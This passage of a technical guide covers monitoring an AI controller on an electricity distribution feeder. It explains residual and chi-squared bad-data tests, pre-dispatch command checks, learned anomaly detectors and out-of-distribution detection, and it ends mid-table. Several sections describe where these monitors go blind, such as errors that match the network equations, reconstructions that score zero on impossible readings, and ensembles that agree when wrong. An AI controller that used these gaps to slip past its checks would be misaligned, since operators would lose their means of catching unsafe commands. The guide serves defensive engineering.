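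*r* = *z* − *h*(*x̂*)

Range checks should run first. *pandapower* (2017), which describes an open-source tool for analysing grids, warns that the calculation may never settle on an answer if the measurements include bad data. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues note that errors of more than 100 standard deviations are easy to filter out beforehand.

Two tests are then used to detect smaller errors. The chi-squared test uses the minimised sum, *J*(*x̂*), to check whether the measurements as a whole fit the network. If every error is random and normally distributed with the stated standard deviation, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns (the degrees of freedom). A much larger sum means that something does not fit.

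In the balance example, three meters measure two unknown flows, leaving one degree of freedom. With the faulty reading of 55.2 MW, *J* is 40.3 (6.35 squared). A test that allows 5% false alarms has a threshold of 3.84, so it clearly raises an alarm. But the least-squares fit spreads the error equally over the three meters, changing each reading by 1.83 MW, so there is still no way to tell which meter is wrong.

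Now suppose the larger line has a second meter, equally accurate, which reads 50.0 MW. With four measurements of two flows, *J* is 67.5 against a threshold of 5.99. The largest-normalised-residual test can now identify the bad meter. It divides the size of each residual by the standard deviation that the residual would have if every meter were sound:

*r*ᵢᴺ = |*r*ᵢ| / √Ωᵢᵢ

*Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) gives the matrix of residual variances as

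Ω = *R* − *H*(*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ

where *R* holds the variances of the meters and *H* describes how much each measurement changes when the state changes slightly. The subtraction is there because the fit bends towards each reading, which makes the residual smaller than the meter's actual error.

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger line | 55.2 | 52.0 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
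| Larger line, second meter | 50.0 | 52.0 | −2.0 | 5.2 |
| Smaller line | 30.1 | 28.9 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Outgoing power | 79.8 | 81.0 | −1.2 | 3.7 |

The usual threshold for a normalised residual is 3, and all four meters exceed it, although only one is faulty. The software therefore removes only the meter with the largest residual and estimates the state again. The three remaining readings differ by 0.3 MW, about a third of a standard deviation, so the process stops. If one meter is wrong and the rest are accurate, no other meter can have a larger normalised residual than the faulty one, so the method removes the right meter.

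On a large network, the two tests can disagree. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection* gives an example with 500 degrees of freedom, where the chi-squared threshold is about 553 and the sum averages 500 when no meter is faulty. An error that gives one meter a normalised residual of 5 adds only about 25 to the sum, so the network would usually pass the overall test even though that meter is clearly wrong. By default, Oracle's software tests individual meters only if the overall test fails, but a utility can change this setting. Testing them every time produces more false alarms, because an average of 1.35 out of 500 sound meters exceed a threshold of 3 by chance in each run. JuliaGrid's *Bad Data Analysis*, a tutorial for another grid-analysis package, sets the threshold at 4.

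These calculations are fast enough for a controller that acts every hour. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) reports that PJM, which operates a large transmission network in the eastern United States, runs its state estimator every one to two minutes.

### When two meters are wrong

The method is less reliable if two nearby meters fail together. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a straight line to seven points, the last two of which are wrong. The wrong points pull the line towards them, and the fifth point, which is correct, has the largest normalised residual (24.4, against 16.9 and 14.6 for the wrong ones). The standard procedure would therefore discard a correct measurement. Their paper cites an analysis in which this happened for 10% of the possible errors in a pair of related meters.

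Their remedy is to calculate what each residual would be if a suspect measurement were absent. With the seventh point left out, the sixth stands out, with a normalised residual of 31.0. The software can derive these figures from the original estimate instead of computing a new estimate for each suspect measurement. The method assumes that bad measurements interact at most in pairs, which may not hold if one communications fault affects a whole substation.

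A more basic limit is that errors consistent with the network equations leave the residual unchanged, so no choice of threshold will reveal them.

### Feeders with few meters and faulty records

Engineers developed state estimation on transmission networks, which have far more meters than distribution feeders. Eurelectric's *Bayernwerk* (2024), a case study of a German grid operator, says companies historically planned low- and medium-voltage grids with virtually no ability to observe them.

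*Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) defines the state of a feeder with *n* buses as 2(*n* − 1) unknowns, a voltage and an angle at every bus except the reference. A feeder with 100 buses therefore has 198 unknowns. If it has only 30 measurements, the software needs at least 168 more values before it can calculate the state. Engineers fill this gap with demand forecasts, which they call pseudo-measurements.

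Pseudo-measurements let the software produce an answer, but they make errors much harder to detect. Suppose the outgoing meter in the balance example does not exist, and the utility uses a demand forecast of 79.8 MW with a standard deviation of 8 MW. The faulty reading of 55.2 MW still produces a mismatch of 5.5 MW, but the standard deviation of the mismatch is now

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 8²) ≈ 8.0 MW

An error has shrunk from 6.35 standard deviations to 0.69, so the monitor raises no alarm. The utility could restore the alarm by installing one meter, which would be more effective than any better algorithm. It should first add meters where the AI controller depends on a reading that no other meter can check.

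The test also assumes that the utility has stated the size of each error correctly. Meter makers specify how accurate their products are, but the accuracy of a demand forecast varies with the weather and the customer. *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* (2025) proposes an estimator that allows for mistakes in how the forecast errors are described. According to the paper, this may be the first work to address the problem directly in distribution networks.

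Wrong network data causes a different problem, because *h* then doesn't match the actual feeder. Li and colleagues found that Oncor's records of how customers connect to the grid, and on which phase, were only about 80% accurate. *Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference* (2026) attributes such discrepancies to construction, emergency repairs, changes to customers' service and databases that update at different times.

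*Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) tested a learned state estimator on a 48-bus feeder with line properties that were wrong by 5%, 10% or 20%, and with one, three or five customers assigned to the wrong phase. The wrong phases hurt the estimates most. A wrong phase puts a customer's demand in the wrong equation, while an error in a line's properties changes a number in the equations.

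Residual tests can miss small mistakes in the records, as they did on Xia's simulated feeder. Larger mistakes may set off an alarm that looks like a meter fault. The pandapower paper notes that a failed chi-squared test can mean either bad measurements or a network model that doesn't match them. If the model is wrong, removing the meter with the largest residual may discard a good meter. A large residual that keeps returning at the same place, even after a technician has replaced the meter, is a reason to inspect the records.

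Utilities can also check the records with simple physics. Li and colleagues compared each customer's distance from the assigned transformer with the distance to the nearest one, and treated a high ratio as suspicious. They also looked for customers whose voltage did not rise and fall with that of others on the same transformer. With further steps to correct the errors, they reported over 95% accuracy on three feeders with 8,331 meters. A utility should check and correct its records before relying on a residual test, since every threshold depends on the network model.

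### Commands that obey every physical law

A residual test establishes whether the measurements agree with the network equations. It does not establish whether the grid is in a safe state. Suppose the voltage at the end of the example feeder is 1.038 p.u., and each additional megawatt from a nearby battery raises it by 0.02. The controller should tell the battery to discharge at 80 kW, but a scale error turns this into 800 kW. The voltage rises to

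1.038 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.054 p.u.

That is above the limit of 1.05. Yet every meter works, power balances at every bus, and the measured voltage is exactly what the equations predict for a battery discharging at 800 kW. The residuals are all close to zero before and after the command.

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) produced this kind of failure on a simulated rural feeder. A forecasting agent, a state-estimation agent and a dispatch agent passed their results along a chain every 15 minutes. In the worst case, a unit or scale error in the dispatch agent's message pushed the highest voltage to 1.067 p.u. and put seven buses over the limit. No measurement was faulty and no agent reported an error.

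The remedy is to apply the network equations to the command before it takes effect. Bahi and Masrur start from the estimated voltages, *v*, and predict the result as

*v* + *S*Δ*p*

where Δ*p* is the change in power that the command would cause at each bus, and *S* holds the sensitivity of every voltage to power at every bus. The monitor then compares the prediction with the operating limits. On the example feeder it would have to do this for all 21 settings together, since two batteries could each be harmless alone and exceed the limit together.

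The researchers applied several other simple checks to the agents' messages. They compared the power measured at the substation with the total that the forecasts implied. They looked for solar forecasts above anything recorded for the same month and time of day. They also checked the dispatch agent's stated expectations against the equations. If the agent claimed that the highest voltage would be 1.02 p.u. and the equations gave 1.06, either the command or the explanation was wrong.

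A learned model combined all these residuals into a score, and another program repaired commands that failed. With this protection, the voltage in the worst case ended at 1.043 p.u. instead of 1.067. No bus readings left the permitted range on the test days, compared with 0.07% without protection. Simpler detectors did nearly as well with the same repair program, so the learned score may have added little. The system still missed most messages that were out of date but consistent with one another.

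If the starting voltage is wrong by 0.01 p.u., the predicted voltage will be wrong by the same amount. The sensitivities are also approximations, and they become less accurate as the feeder moves away from the conditions under which engineers calculated them. A utility should therefore make the limit for predictions somewhat stricter than the true one, for example 1.04 p.u. instead of 1.05, and accept that the monitor will stop some harmless commands.

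A controller can cause harm without breaking any voltage or power limit. The controller that moves its tap changer every hour to save a trivial amount of energy would pass every check described so far. A daily limit on tap movements would catch it, but somebody has to think of each operating limit first. This is the main reason to add detectors that learn what normal behaviour looks like.

### Why these checks come first

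A utility can run all of these checks on an AI controller's first day, because they need no training data. They need equipment ratings, meter accuracies and a correct network model, which the utility should already have. The checks also do not depend on a learned model that might fail in the same way as the controller.

These checks are also easy to audit. Anyone with the three readings and the meters' accuracy can repeat the balance calculation by hand and get 6.35 standard deviations. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, the standard that the guide explains, requires transmission operators to have criteria for the quality of their real-time data. It accepts dated logs and checklists as evidence that staff followed the procedure. The standard does not cover a local feeder, but a distribution utility could keep the same kind of record for its monitor.

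The checks should also run before any learned detector processes the data. If readings from a frozen meter get into the training records, the detector learns to treat a flat line as normal. An alarm from a simple check is also easier to act on because it can include the meter or command, the limit and the size of the violation, so the operator knows what to verify.

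## Detectors trained on grid data

A detector trained on a feeder's history can flag unusual behavior that no written limit covers, such as a tap changer moving every hour. Suppose a conventional regulator ran the example feeder before the AI controller did, and moved the tap four times a day on average and never more than nine. A detector trained on those records would raise an alarm at 24 movements a day. But if it were trained only on records from the AI controller's months in service, it would treat 24 as normal.

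### Values that are abnormal only in context

*Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute anomalies, which differ significantly from normal data in any context, from contextual anomalies, which are abnormal only in some contexts. For example, an output of 1.5 MW from a 2 MW solar park on the feeder is ordinary at noon in June but impossible at midnight. A range check from 0 to 2 MW passes both readings.

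An engineer could easily write a rule that flags solar output at midnight, but a rule for a reading of 1.5 MW at ten on an overcast March morning, when two neighbouring parks are at a fifth of their capacity, is harder to write. There are too many combinations of hour, season, cloud and neighbouring output to cover by hand, so a learned detector uses past data to estimate what is normal in each. It can forecast a value, reconstruct a set of readings, or measure how far current readings are from past ones.

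### Forecasting

Engineers first train a model to predict a reading, *y*ₜ, from its own recent values and from its context, such as the hour, the sunshine and the output of nearby parks. They then run the model on normal records that it has not seen and calculate the standard deviation of its errors, σ. In service, the monitor computes

score = |*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ| / σ

where *ŷ*ₜ is the forecast, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. If the forecast for the overcast morning is 0.4 MW and σ is 0.1 MW, a reading of 1.5 MW scores 11.

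The value of σ should depend on context too. If a detector uses a single σ of 0.1 MW, based on daytime errors, for every hour, a midnight reading of 0.2 MW from a solar park scores only 2, although the park cannot produce anything at midnight. A separate σ for each hour of the day would fix this.

A forecasting detector needs mostly normal records that cover every season, as well as live context data such as weather. If the weather feed freezes, the detector will raise alarms about healthy meters. The detector is good at catching sudden departures from its forecast, provided that the reading is predictable.

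A model that forecasts each reading from the meter's earlier readings is worse at catching faults that persist. If a meter sticks at 1.5 MW at two in the afternoon, the model's forecast for three o'clock starts from the false reading. If a meter drifts a little each day, the forecast drifts with it. The utility can run a second model that uses only the context, not the meter's history. Its forecasts will be less accurate, but a fault in the meter can't affect them.

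### Reconstruction

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the original set. Training on normal data reduces the average squared difference between the *n* readings and their reconstruction, and the monitor uses the same quantity as its score:

score = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²

Suppose three solar parks are close enough to have the same weather, so each produces about the same share of its capacity. A simple autoencoder could compress the three readings into their average and restore all three from that number. Readings of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.78 have an average of 0.80 and a score of about 0.0003. If the third meter fails and reads 0.20, the average falls to 0.61, the errors are 0.19, 0.21 and −0.41, and the score rises to 0.08, about 300 times higher. The method therefore catches readings that no longer fit together,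 even when each is ordinary on its own. It needs readings that normally move together and a training record with few faults, because an autoencoder can also learn to restore faulty readings.

The same example shows how the method fails. If all three parks report 1.60, or 160% of their capacity, the average is 1.60, the reconstruction is perfect and the score is zero. Readings of 0.80 from all three at midnight also score zero, unless the hour is one of the inputs.

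*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that, with any linear autoencoder, points can lie arbitrarily far from all normal data and still have a reconstruction error of zero. The same is true of principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method that compresses data in much the same way. The proof does not extend to every nonlinear network, so Bouman and Heskes looked for the same failure in experiments. They trained one autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then found an artificial image that resembled none of them and had an error of 0.014. The lowest error of any training image was 8.47, so the autoencoder scored the artificial image as more normal than every training image.

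Bouman and Heskes did not test grid data, and the failure did not appear in every network they trained. It depended on the random starting values and sometimes appeared or disappeared from one round of training to the next. A utility's detector may therefore perform well in tests and still have such a blind spot. They recommend searching for blind spots before relying on the detector. Running a range check on each reading first would also catch the solar parks at 160%.

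PCA may do as well as a neural network when the readings are related in simple ways. *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection of Correlated Sensor Data* (2025) compared the two on simulated sensor readings with shifted averages or randomly erased values, and found PCA more sensitive. It warns that this sensitivity could cause more false alarms when anomalies are rare, as they are on most feeders.

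### Distance from past data

The third approach treats the current readings as a point in space and measures how isolated that point is from past ones, without a forecast or reconstruction. *Automated Neural Network Auditing (ANNA) for Energy Market Settlements* (2026) describes two common measures, the distance to the nearest neighbours in the past data and the distance to the centre of the nearest cluster. An isolation forest, another popular method, splits the data at random and counts the splits it takes to separate a point from the rest, which tend to be fewer for anomalies.

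These methods need a past example close to every normal state, and readings on comparable scales. If one input is in volts and another in megawatts, the voltages will dominate the distance. The methods flag states unlike any in the past data, such as record demand on a day with no sunshine. With sunshine and output as the two inputs, they also flag the solar park's output at midnight, since no past point lies near zero sunshine and 1.5 MW.

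They become much weaker as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the monitor compares 59 readings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the most similar past hour differs by 0.2 in every one of them. The distance is

√(59 × 0.2²) ≈ 1.54

If one reading is then wrong by 0.8, the distance becomes

√(58 × 0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.72

A gross error in one meter has raised the distance by only 12%, which the monitor could easily mistake for a slightly unusual day.

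Testing each reading separately avoids this but can cause many false alarms. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports such a test on a simulated grid with 118 buses and 255 readings. The test raised an alarm whenever any reading was three or more standard deviations from its average, which produced false alarms on 22% of normal snapshots. If the readings had been independent and normally distributed, the figure would have been about 50%.

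### Labelled faults or normal data only

Engineers can also train a detector to distinguish normal from faulty data using labelled examples of both. *Unsupervised Detection of Spatiotemporal Anomalies in PMU Data Using Transformer-Based BiGAN* (2025) describes such classifiers as accurate but heavily dependent on labelled faults, which are scarce and expensive to obtain. The shortage is worse for AI controllers because utilities have not published any labelled records of controller failures on a live grid. A classifier for the example feeder would have to learn from simulated failures, and might not recognise kinds of failure that the engineers had not simulated.

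A detector trained only on normal data can raise an alarm for a failure that nobody has imagined, because it doesn't rely on a list of known faults. It can also raise one for a harmless event, such as a street festival. It can't tell the two apart, so someone has to investigate both.

Researchers use the names for these approaches inconsistently. Bouman and Heskes use "semi-supervised" for training on normal data only, and "unsupervised" for training on an unlabelled mixture of normal and faulty data. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a survey of grid detectors, uses "semi-supervised" for a combination of supervised and unsupervised learning. Someone judging a vendor's detector should therefore ask what the training data contained. They should also ask how the vendor chose the alarm threshold, since this often requires labelled faults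 even when the training did not.

### Nine algorithms on three national grids

Gillioz and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled training on models of three transmission grids. They tested 33 power plants, mostly hydroelectric, because hydro plants change output erratically to follow demand, which makes them hard to predict.

| Grid | Load buses | Generators | Plants tested |
|---|---|---|---|
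| Switzerland | 163 | 36 | 10 hydro |
| Spain | 908 | 61 | 9 hydro, 2 coal, 1 gas |
| Germany | 560 | 101 | 6 gas, 5 coal |

The data were 20 years of synthetic hourly values. Demand followed each country's historical daily, weekly and seasonal patterns, and an optimisation program calculated what each plant would produce. The researchers left out cross-border flows so that a detector could not find an anomaly simply by checking whether power balanced.

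They created the anomalies by changing a plant's reported output in 10% of the hours. The false report showed full output if the plant was running below half its rated power, and zero if it was running above half. For example, a 200 MW plant producing 60 MW would appear to be producing 200 MW. Each anomaly changed only one hour's reading. Hydro plants often run at full output or stand idle, so most of these false values were abnormal only in context.

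Seven of the nine algorithms were classifiers trained on labelled anomalies: naive Bayes (a simple statistical baseline), nearest neighbours, a support-vector machine, a random forest, gradient-boosted decision trees, a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) and an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences). The other two were forecasting versions of the perceptron and the LSTM. Gillioz and colleagues scored them all by

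*F*₂ = 5*TP* / (5*TP* + 4*FN* + *FP*)

where *TP* is the number of anomalies detected, *FN* the number missed and *FP* the number of false alarms. A missed anomaly therefore counts four times as much as a false alarm, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The boosted trees, the perceptron and the LSTM were the best classifiers, with no significant difference between their *F*₂ scores. The LSTM always missed fewer than 5% of the anomalies, and at most 12% of its alarms were false, so its *F*₂ was at least 0.93. The other two raised fewer false alarms, typically below 5%, but missed more anomalies. The support-vector machine did considerably worse, and nearest neighbours did worse than even the naive Bayes baseline.

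Gillioz and colleagues attribute the gap to the contextual nature of the anomalies. When they plotted normal and false reports together, the two groups mostly overlapped. A few anomalies stood out by their pattern over time, such as a plant that appeared to switch off for one hour, but most did not. A neural network can learn how one plant's output depends on the others and on the previous hours. A nearest-neighbour method compares all the inputs at once, and an on/off anomaly changes only one of them. Boosted trees also performed well. The paper's discussion groups them with the neural networks, but they are decision trees.

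The forecasting versions did nearly as well as the best classifiers. Their forecasts explained 95% of the variation in output on average, with a typical error of 6% to 7% of a plant's rated power. The error ranged from 2% at the most predictable plants to 16% at the least predictable. This is encouraging for a utility with no labelled faults, but the comparison slightly favours the forecasting models because the researchers chose their alarm thresholds to give the best results on the labelled on/off anomalies, even though they called the models unsupervised.

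The models did not need much data about the rest of the grid. Adding a plant's output in the previous hour cut the perceptron's forecasting error from around 20% to less than 10%, while longer histories helped only slightly. Measurements of demand did not help at all, perhaps because the useful information was spread over hundreds of inputs. Gillioz and colleagues recommend using the plant's output over the last 24 hours and the current output of every other generator, which makes 59 inputs for Switzerland. With 180 inputs, the perceptron classifier took about seven minutes per plant to train on an ordinary laptop, compared with 86 for the boosted trees.

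The researchers also tested what happens when several plants report false values at once. They trained the forecasting perceptron without simultaneous anomalies, then added on/off anomalies at one, two or three of the other 35 Swiss generators, covering every combination (35, 595 and 6,545 respectively). The average score barely changed. Most false reports had little effect on the forecast for another plant, and the effects of random combinations tended to cancel out. However, some combinations lowered the score noticeably. In the worst cases, each additional anomaly made large forecasting errors about 1.5 times as common, although they remained rare.

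The average is reassuring only if faults at different plants are unrelated. If several plants share one data link, their readings may all drop to zero together, and those errors would not cancel out. A utility should test the combinations of faults that its own communications network could produce.

### What simulated anomalies leave open

On/off anomalies are very large. Gillioz and colleagues set their thresholds for errors of at least 50 MW, and say that lower thresholds could detect smaller ones. But the typical forecasting error is 6.5%, or 13 MW at a 200 MW plant, so a reading that is off by 15 MW is hardly distinguishable from an ordinary forecasting error. The anomalies also lasted only an hour and followed correct readings. Since the forecasts improved so much when they included the previous hour's reading, they would probably get worse if that reading were also false.

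The normal data were also unrealistically uniform. One optimisation program set the output of every plant in the study, whereas real plants also follow contracts, maintenance schedules and their operators' judgement. A detector trained on real records would have to learn a wider range of normal behaviour, and would probably need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

Simulated anomalies are often far too common, and the readings they alter are often too unrelated to each other. *Power Interpretable Causal ODE Networks*, a 2026 paper on explaining grid anomalies, tested its method on series of 30,000 samples with 3,000 anomalies in each, the same 10% share that Gillioz and colleagues used. Such a high share makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in service. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* altered three randomly chosen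 readings by 15% in each faulty snapshot. Real faults are rarely so scattered. A wrong phase label or a failed radio link affects related readings together, and those readings may still agree with one another.

None of these tests included an AI controller, whose failures may appear only in its commands. Attackers can also mislead learned detectors by manipulating measurements, so a high score on random faults is not evidence that a detector is secure.

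### Results on recorded data

Recorded data from real networks are harder to get. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger had support from the Canadian utility London Hydro for *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025), but confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing the data. Other researchers therefore can't check the results or try a simpler method on the same records.

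France's grid operator RTE has published more than 12,000 recordings of faults on high-voltage lines. *Early Anomaly-Onset Detection based on Wigner-Ville Distribution Slice Spectra* (Piedad, Prieto-Araujo and Gomis-Bellmunt, 2026) uses them to compare autoencoders with a simple distance score. The score converts a short stretch of voltage into 128 numbers, calculates how many standard deviations each lies from its normal average, and averages the squares. The paper tests both detectors on 436 voltage waveforms that began normally and then changed, using either the ordinary frequency spectrum or a less common one that also registers interactions between frequencies.

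| Detector | Input | Anomalies detected | Waveforms with a false alarm before the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score | Ordinary spectrum | 99% | 39% |
| Distance score | Interaction spectrum | 88% | 0.7% |
| Autoencoder | Ordinary spectrum | 95% | 23% |
| Autoencoder | Interaction spectrum | 86% | 17% |
| Autoencoder | Raw voltage | 73% | 33% |

The choice of input mattered at least as much as the choice of detector. With the interaction spectrum, the distance score detected slightly more anomalies than the autoencoder and raised far fewer false alarms. With the ordinary spectrum, it detected nearly every anomaly but raised too many false alarms to be useful at that threshold.

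No engineer had marked when each anomaly began, so Piedad and colleagues labeled the start times using another autoencoder, trained on synthetic voltages. They also used it to select the waveforms, keeping 2,170 of roughly 36,000. The table therefore measures agreement with that autoencoder on the cases it could label clearly, and may be a poor guide to performance on cases a utility would find hard.

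Labels that come with a dataset can still be unreliable. In *TokaMind for Power Grid*, Wu, Lee and Chen (2026) trained classifiers on 500 disturbances recorded by 13 US data providers. They scored each disturbance by the depth, duration and speed of the voltage change, and labelled the top quarter severe. One provider contributed 113 events that had identical scores because its records followed a template, and the researchers judged those labels unreliable.

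Wu and colleagues measured performance by *F*₁, which resembles *F*₂ but weights missed events and false alarms equally. In the main test, a fairly simple neural network scored 0.91, while a larger model, first trained on measurements from a nuclear fusion experiment, scored 0.84. Results for individual providers varied widely, from 0.95 for one to 0.78 for another, where more than a third of the severe events went undetected. The remaining providers had no severe events in the test set. They attribute the differences to the structure of each provider's grid, but with only 83 test events, much of the variation could be due to chance. A utility should still expect to retest a detector on its own network, regardless of the detector's score on another.

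An older study is more informative about daily use. In *Acquiring Better Load Estimates by Combining Anomaly and Change Point Detection*, Bouman, Schmeitz and colleagues (2024) used a year of measurements from each of 180 substations of the Dutch utility Alliander. They wanted to remove meter errors and periods when engineers had temporarily rerouted power, so that planners could see the true minimum and maximum load. People labelled every 15-minute reading, marking some as uncertain.

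The researchers first subtracted an independent estimate of the load, built from customers' meters and typical consumption profiles, then looked for anomalies in the difference. An isolation forest did no better than simple control limits around the median. On a scale of 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to missed events, both scored only about 0.2 for events shorter than three days. A method that looks for lasting shifts in the average scored nearly 0.5 for events of six weeks or more, but found hardly any short ones. The best combination searched for long shifts first, then applied control limits to what remained.

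Even with those scores, the combined method gave a maximum load within 10% of the correct value for 88% of the test substations. Alliander has used earlier versions since 2021 in place of a yearly task that took several full-time employees a month. Planners need only the highest and lowest true values of the year, so the method can miss many events without affecting the result. A monitor for an AI controller does not have that margin for error, because a single missed event may damage equipment.

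*Automated Neural Network Auditing (ANNA) for Energy Market Settlements* reports that utilities still rely mainly on simple statistical thresholds to find discrepancies in their settlement accounts. For the example feeder, a sensible first detector would forecast each voltage from the weather, the demand and the controller's 21 settings, and apply control limits to the forecast error. The utility should add an autoencoder only if it catches faults in the feeder's own records that this simpler detector misses.

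## Detecting when the AI controller meets unfamiliar conditions

An anomaly detector trained on a feeder's records can miss conditions that were absent from the AI controller's training data. In the earlier example, the controller was trained only on sunny weekdays and cloudy public holidays. If the feeder's records included dozens of sunny holidays from when it used a conventional regulator, the detector would not flag the next one. The meters would be accurate and the voltages normal, but there would be little reason to trust the controller's commands.

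The monitor has to check the controller as well as the grid. It can measure how much the outputs of a group of trained models differ, or how far the controller's inputs lie from its training data. It can also compare the controller's commands with those of a conventional optimiser.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a set of tests for detectors of unfamiliar conditions, points out that a controller's decisions affect its future inputs. One bad decision may therefore soon lead to stranger conditions. For example, if the controller drains the batteries at noon on a sunny holiday, it starts the evening with a combination of charge and demand that it may never have met in training.

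### Missing knowledge and ordinary randomness

A prediction can be uncertain because the model lacks relevant data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty). *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) separates the two by whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. For example, more records of sunny holidays would make the controller's predictions for them more certain, but no amount of data will reveal exactly when a cloud will pass over a solar park.

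An ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, can estimate both. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes the usual method. Engineers train *M* neural networks from different random starting values, and each network *m* predicts an average, μₘ, and a variance, σₘ². The total variance is then

Var(*Y*) = (1/*M*) Σ σₘ² + (1/*M*) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

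where μ̄ is the mean of the predicted averages. The first term is the randomness that the networks expect, and the second is their disagreement, which serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict what it will cost to run the example feeder for a day:

| Day | Predicted averages (€) | Standard deviation in each prediction (€) | Randomness (€²) | Disagreement (€²) |
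|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weekday | 400, 404, 396, 402, 398 | 20 | 400 | 8 |
| Holiday with broken cloud | 420, 424, 416, 422, 418 | 60 | 3,600 | 8 |
| Sunny holiday | 310, 370, 330, 350, 340 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

A monitor that used total variance would raise an alarm on the cloudy holiday (3,608) before the sunny one (800), even though the controller trained on plenty of cloudy holidays. A monitor that used only the disagreement would correctly flag the sunny holiday instead.

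This separation is only as reliable as the networks' estimates. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses disagreement between models to detect unfamiliar conditions, but acknowledges that disagreement alone does not distinguish noise from a real change. If the training data are few and noisy, the networks may disagree because each has fit different chance patterns in the data.

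### Disagreement between models

It is usually better to compare the ensemble's predicted results, such as the next hour's voltages or the total reward, than its commands. Disagreement over commands can be misleading, because one model might charge battery 3 and another battery 4 with almost the same effect on the feeder. A utility without access to the controller's internal state could train its own ensemble to predict voltages from logged inputs and commands. However, that ensemble would show where the utility's data are sparse, which may not be where the vendor's training data were.

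The review calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in neural networks, although their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Some evidence from other energy research is encouraging. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) used five networks to predict how quickly the plasma in a fusion machine becomes unstable. Disagreement among the networks rose with distance from the training data, and the average error rose from 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement to 18.3 per second in the quarter with the most. The paper adds that a real controller would also need a test of how many dangerous cases the disagreement score catches when a given share of cases is sent for review.

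Measuring disagreement between networks does not directly compare an input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that if the networks converge on similar solutions, the estimated uncertainty will be low even when they are all wrong. Tests are needed to establish whether the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

Disagreement among separately trained networks can signal unfamiliar conditions, but the networks sometimes agree in those conditions too. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process data along the connections of a graph, a natural design for electricity grids. Networks trained from different starting values made very similar predictions, and they kept agreeing after the inputs had shifted and their errors had grown.

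Larger models may make disagreement within an ensemble a less reliable sign of unfamiliar conditions. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), each ensemble member was an average of up to 64 small networks. As the number of networks per member rose, the members disagreed less, even far from the training data, and the ensemble became worse at spotting unfamiliar images. The paper suggests that a single very wide network may behave like such an average. A vendor that upgrades to a larger network could therefore improve the controller's ordinary performance while weakening the monitor.

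### Distance from the training data

The monitor can also compare each set of inputs directly with the controller's training data, using the same distance measures as for grid data. To do this, the utility needs the training data from the vendor, or at least a statistical summary of it, and must replace it whenever the vendor retrains the controller.

Mahalanobis distance needs only a summary. Its square is

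*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

where *x* is the list of current inputs, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances. Because it includes the covariances, the distance can detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

In the holiday example, sunny days in the training data had high demand and cloudy days had low demand. Suppose the correlation between solar output and demand is 0.8. On a sunny weekday, both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, so *d* is 1.6. On a sunny holiday, solar output is 1.5 standard deviations above average and demand is 1.5 below, so *d* is 4.7.

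The formula assumes that the training data form roughly one elliptical cloud. In this example they form two clusters, and a day with average sun and average demand lies midway between them. The formula gives that day a distance of zero, although the training data contain no day like it. A nearest-neighbour or density detector could flag it.

Measuring how far current operation is from past operation can also reveal slow changes. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) used 35 days of acceptable operation as the reference for a controller that sets a temperature. In one test, the equipment delivered one degree less than the controller requested. In another, demand moved into a range missing from the data used to build the controller's prediction model. The distance crossed its threshold in both tests, but the system adjusted the controller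 only after the distance had stayed past the threshold for three days. That delay suits gradual ageing but would be far too long for unusual conditions that last only a day, such as a sunny holiday.

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, moving a walking robot and playing a video game. They trained ten controllers for each task and introduced four faults: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

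| Detector | What it compares | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Density estimate | Current state with training states | 0.715 |
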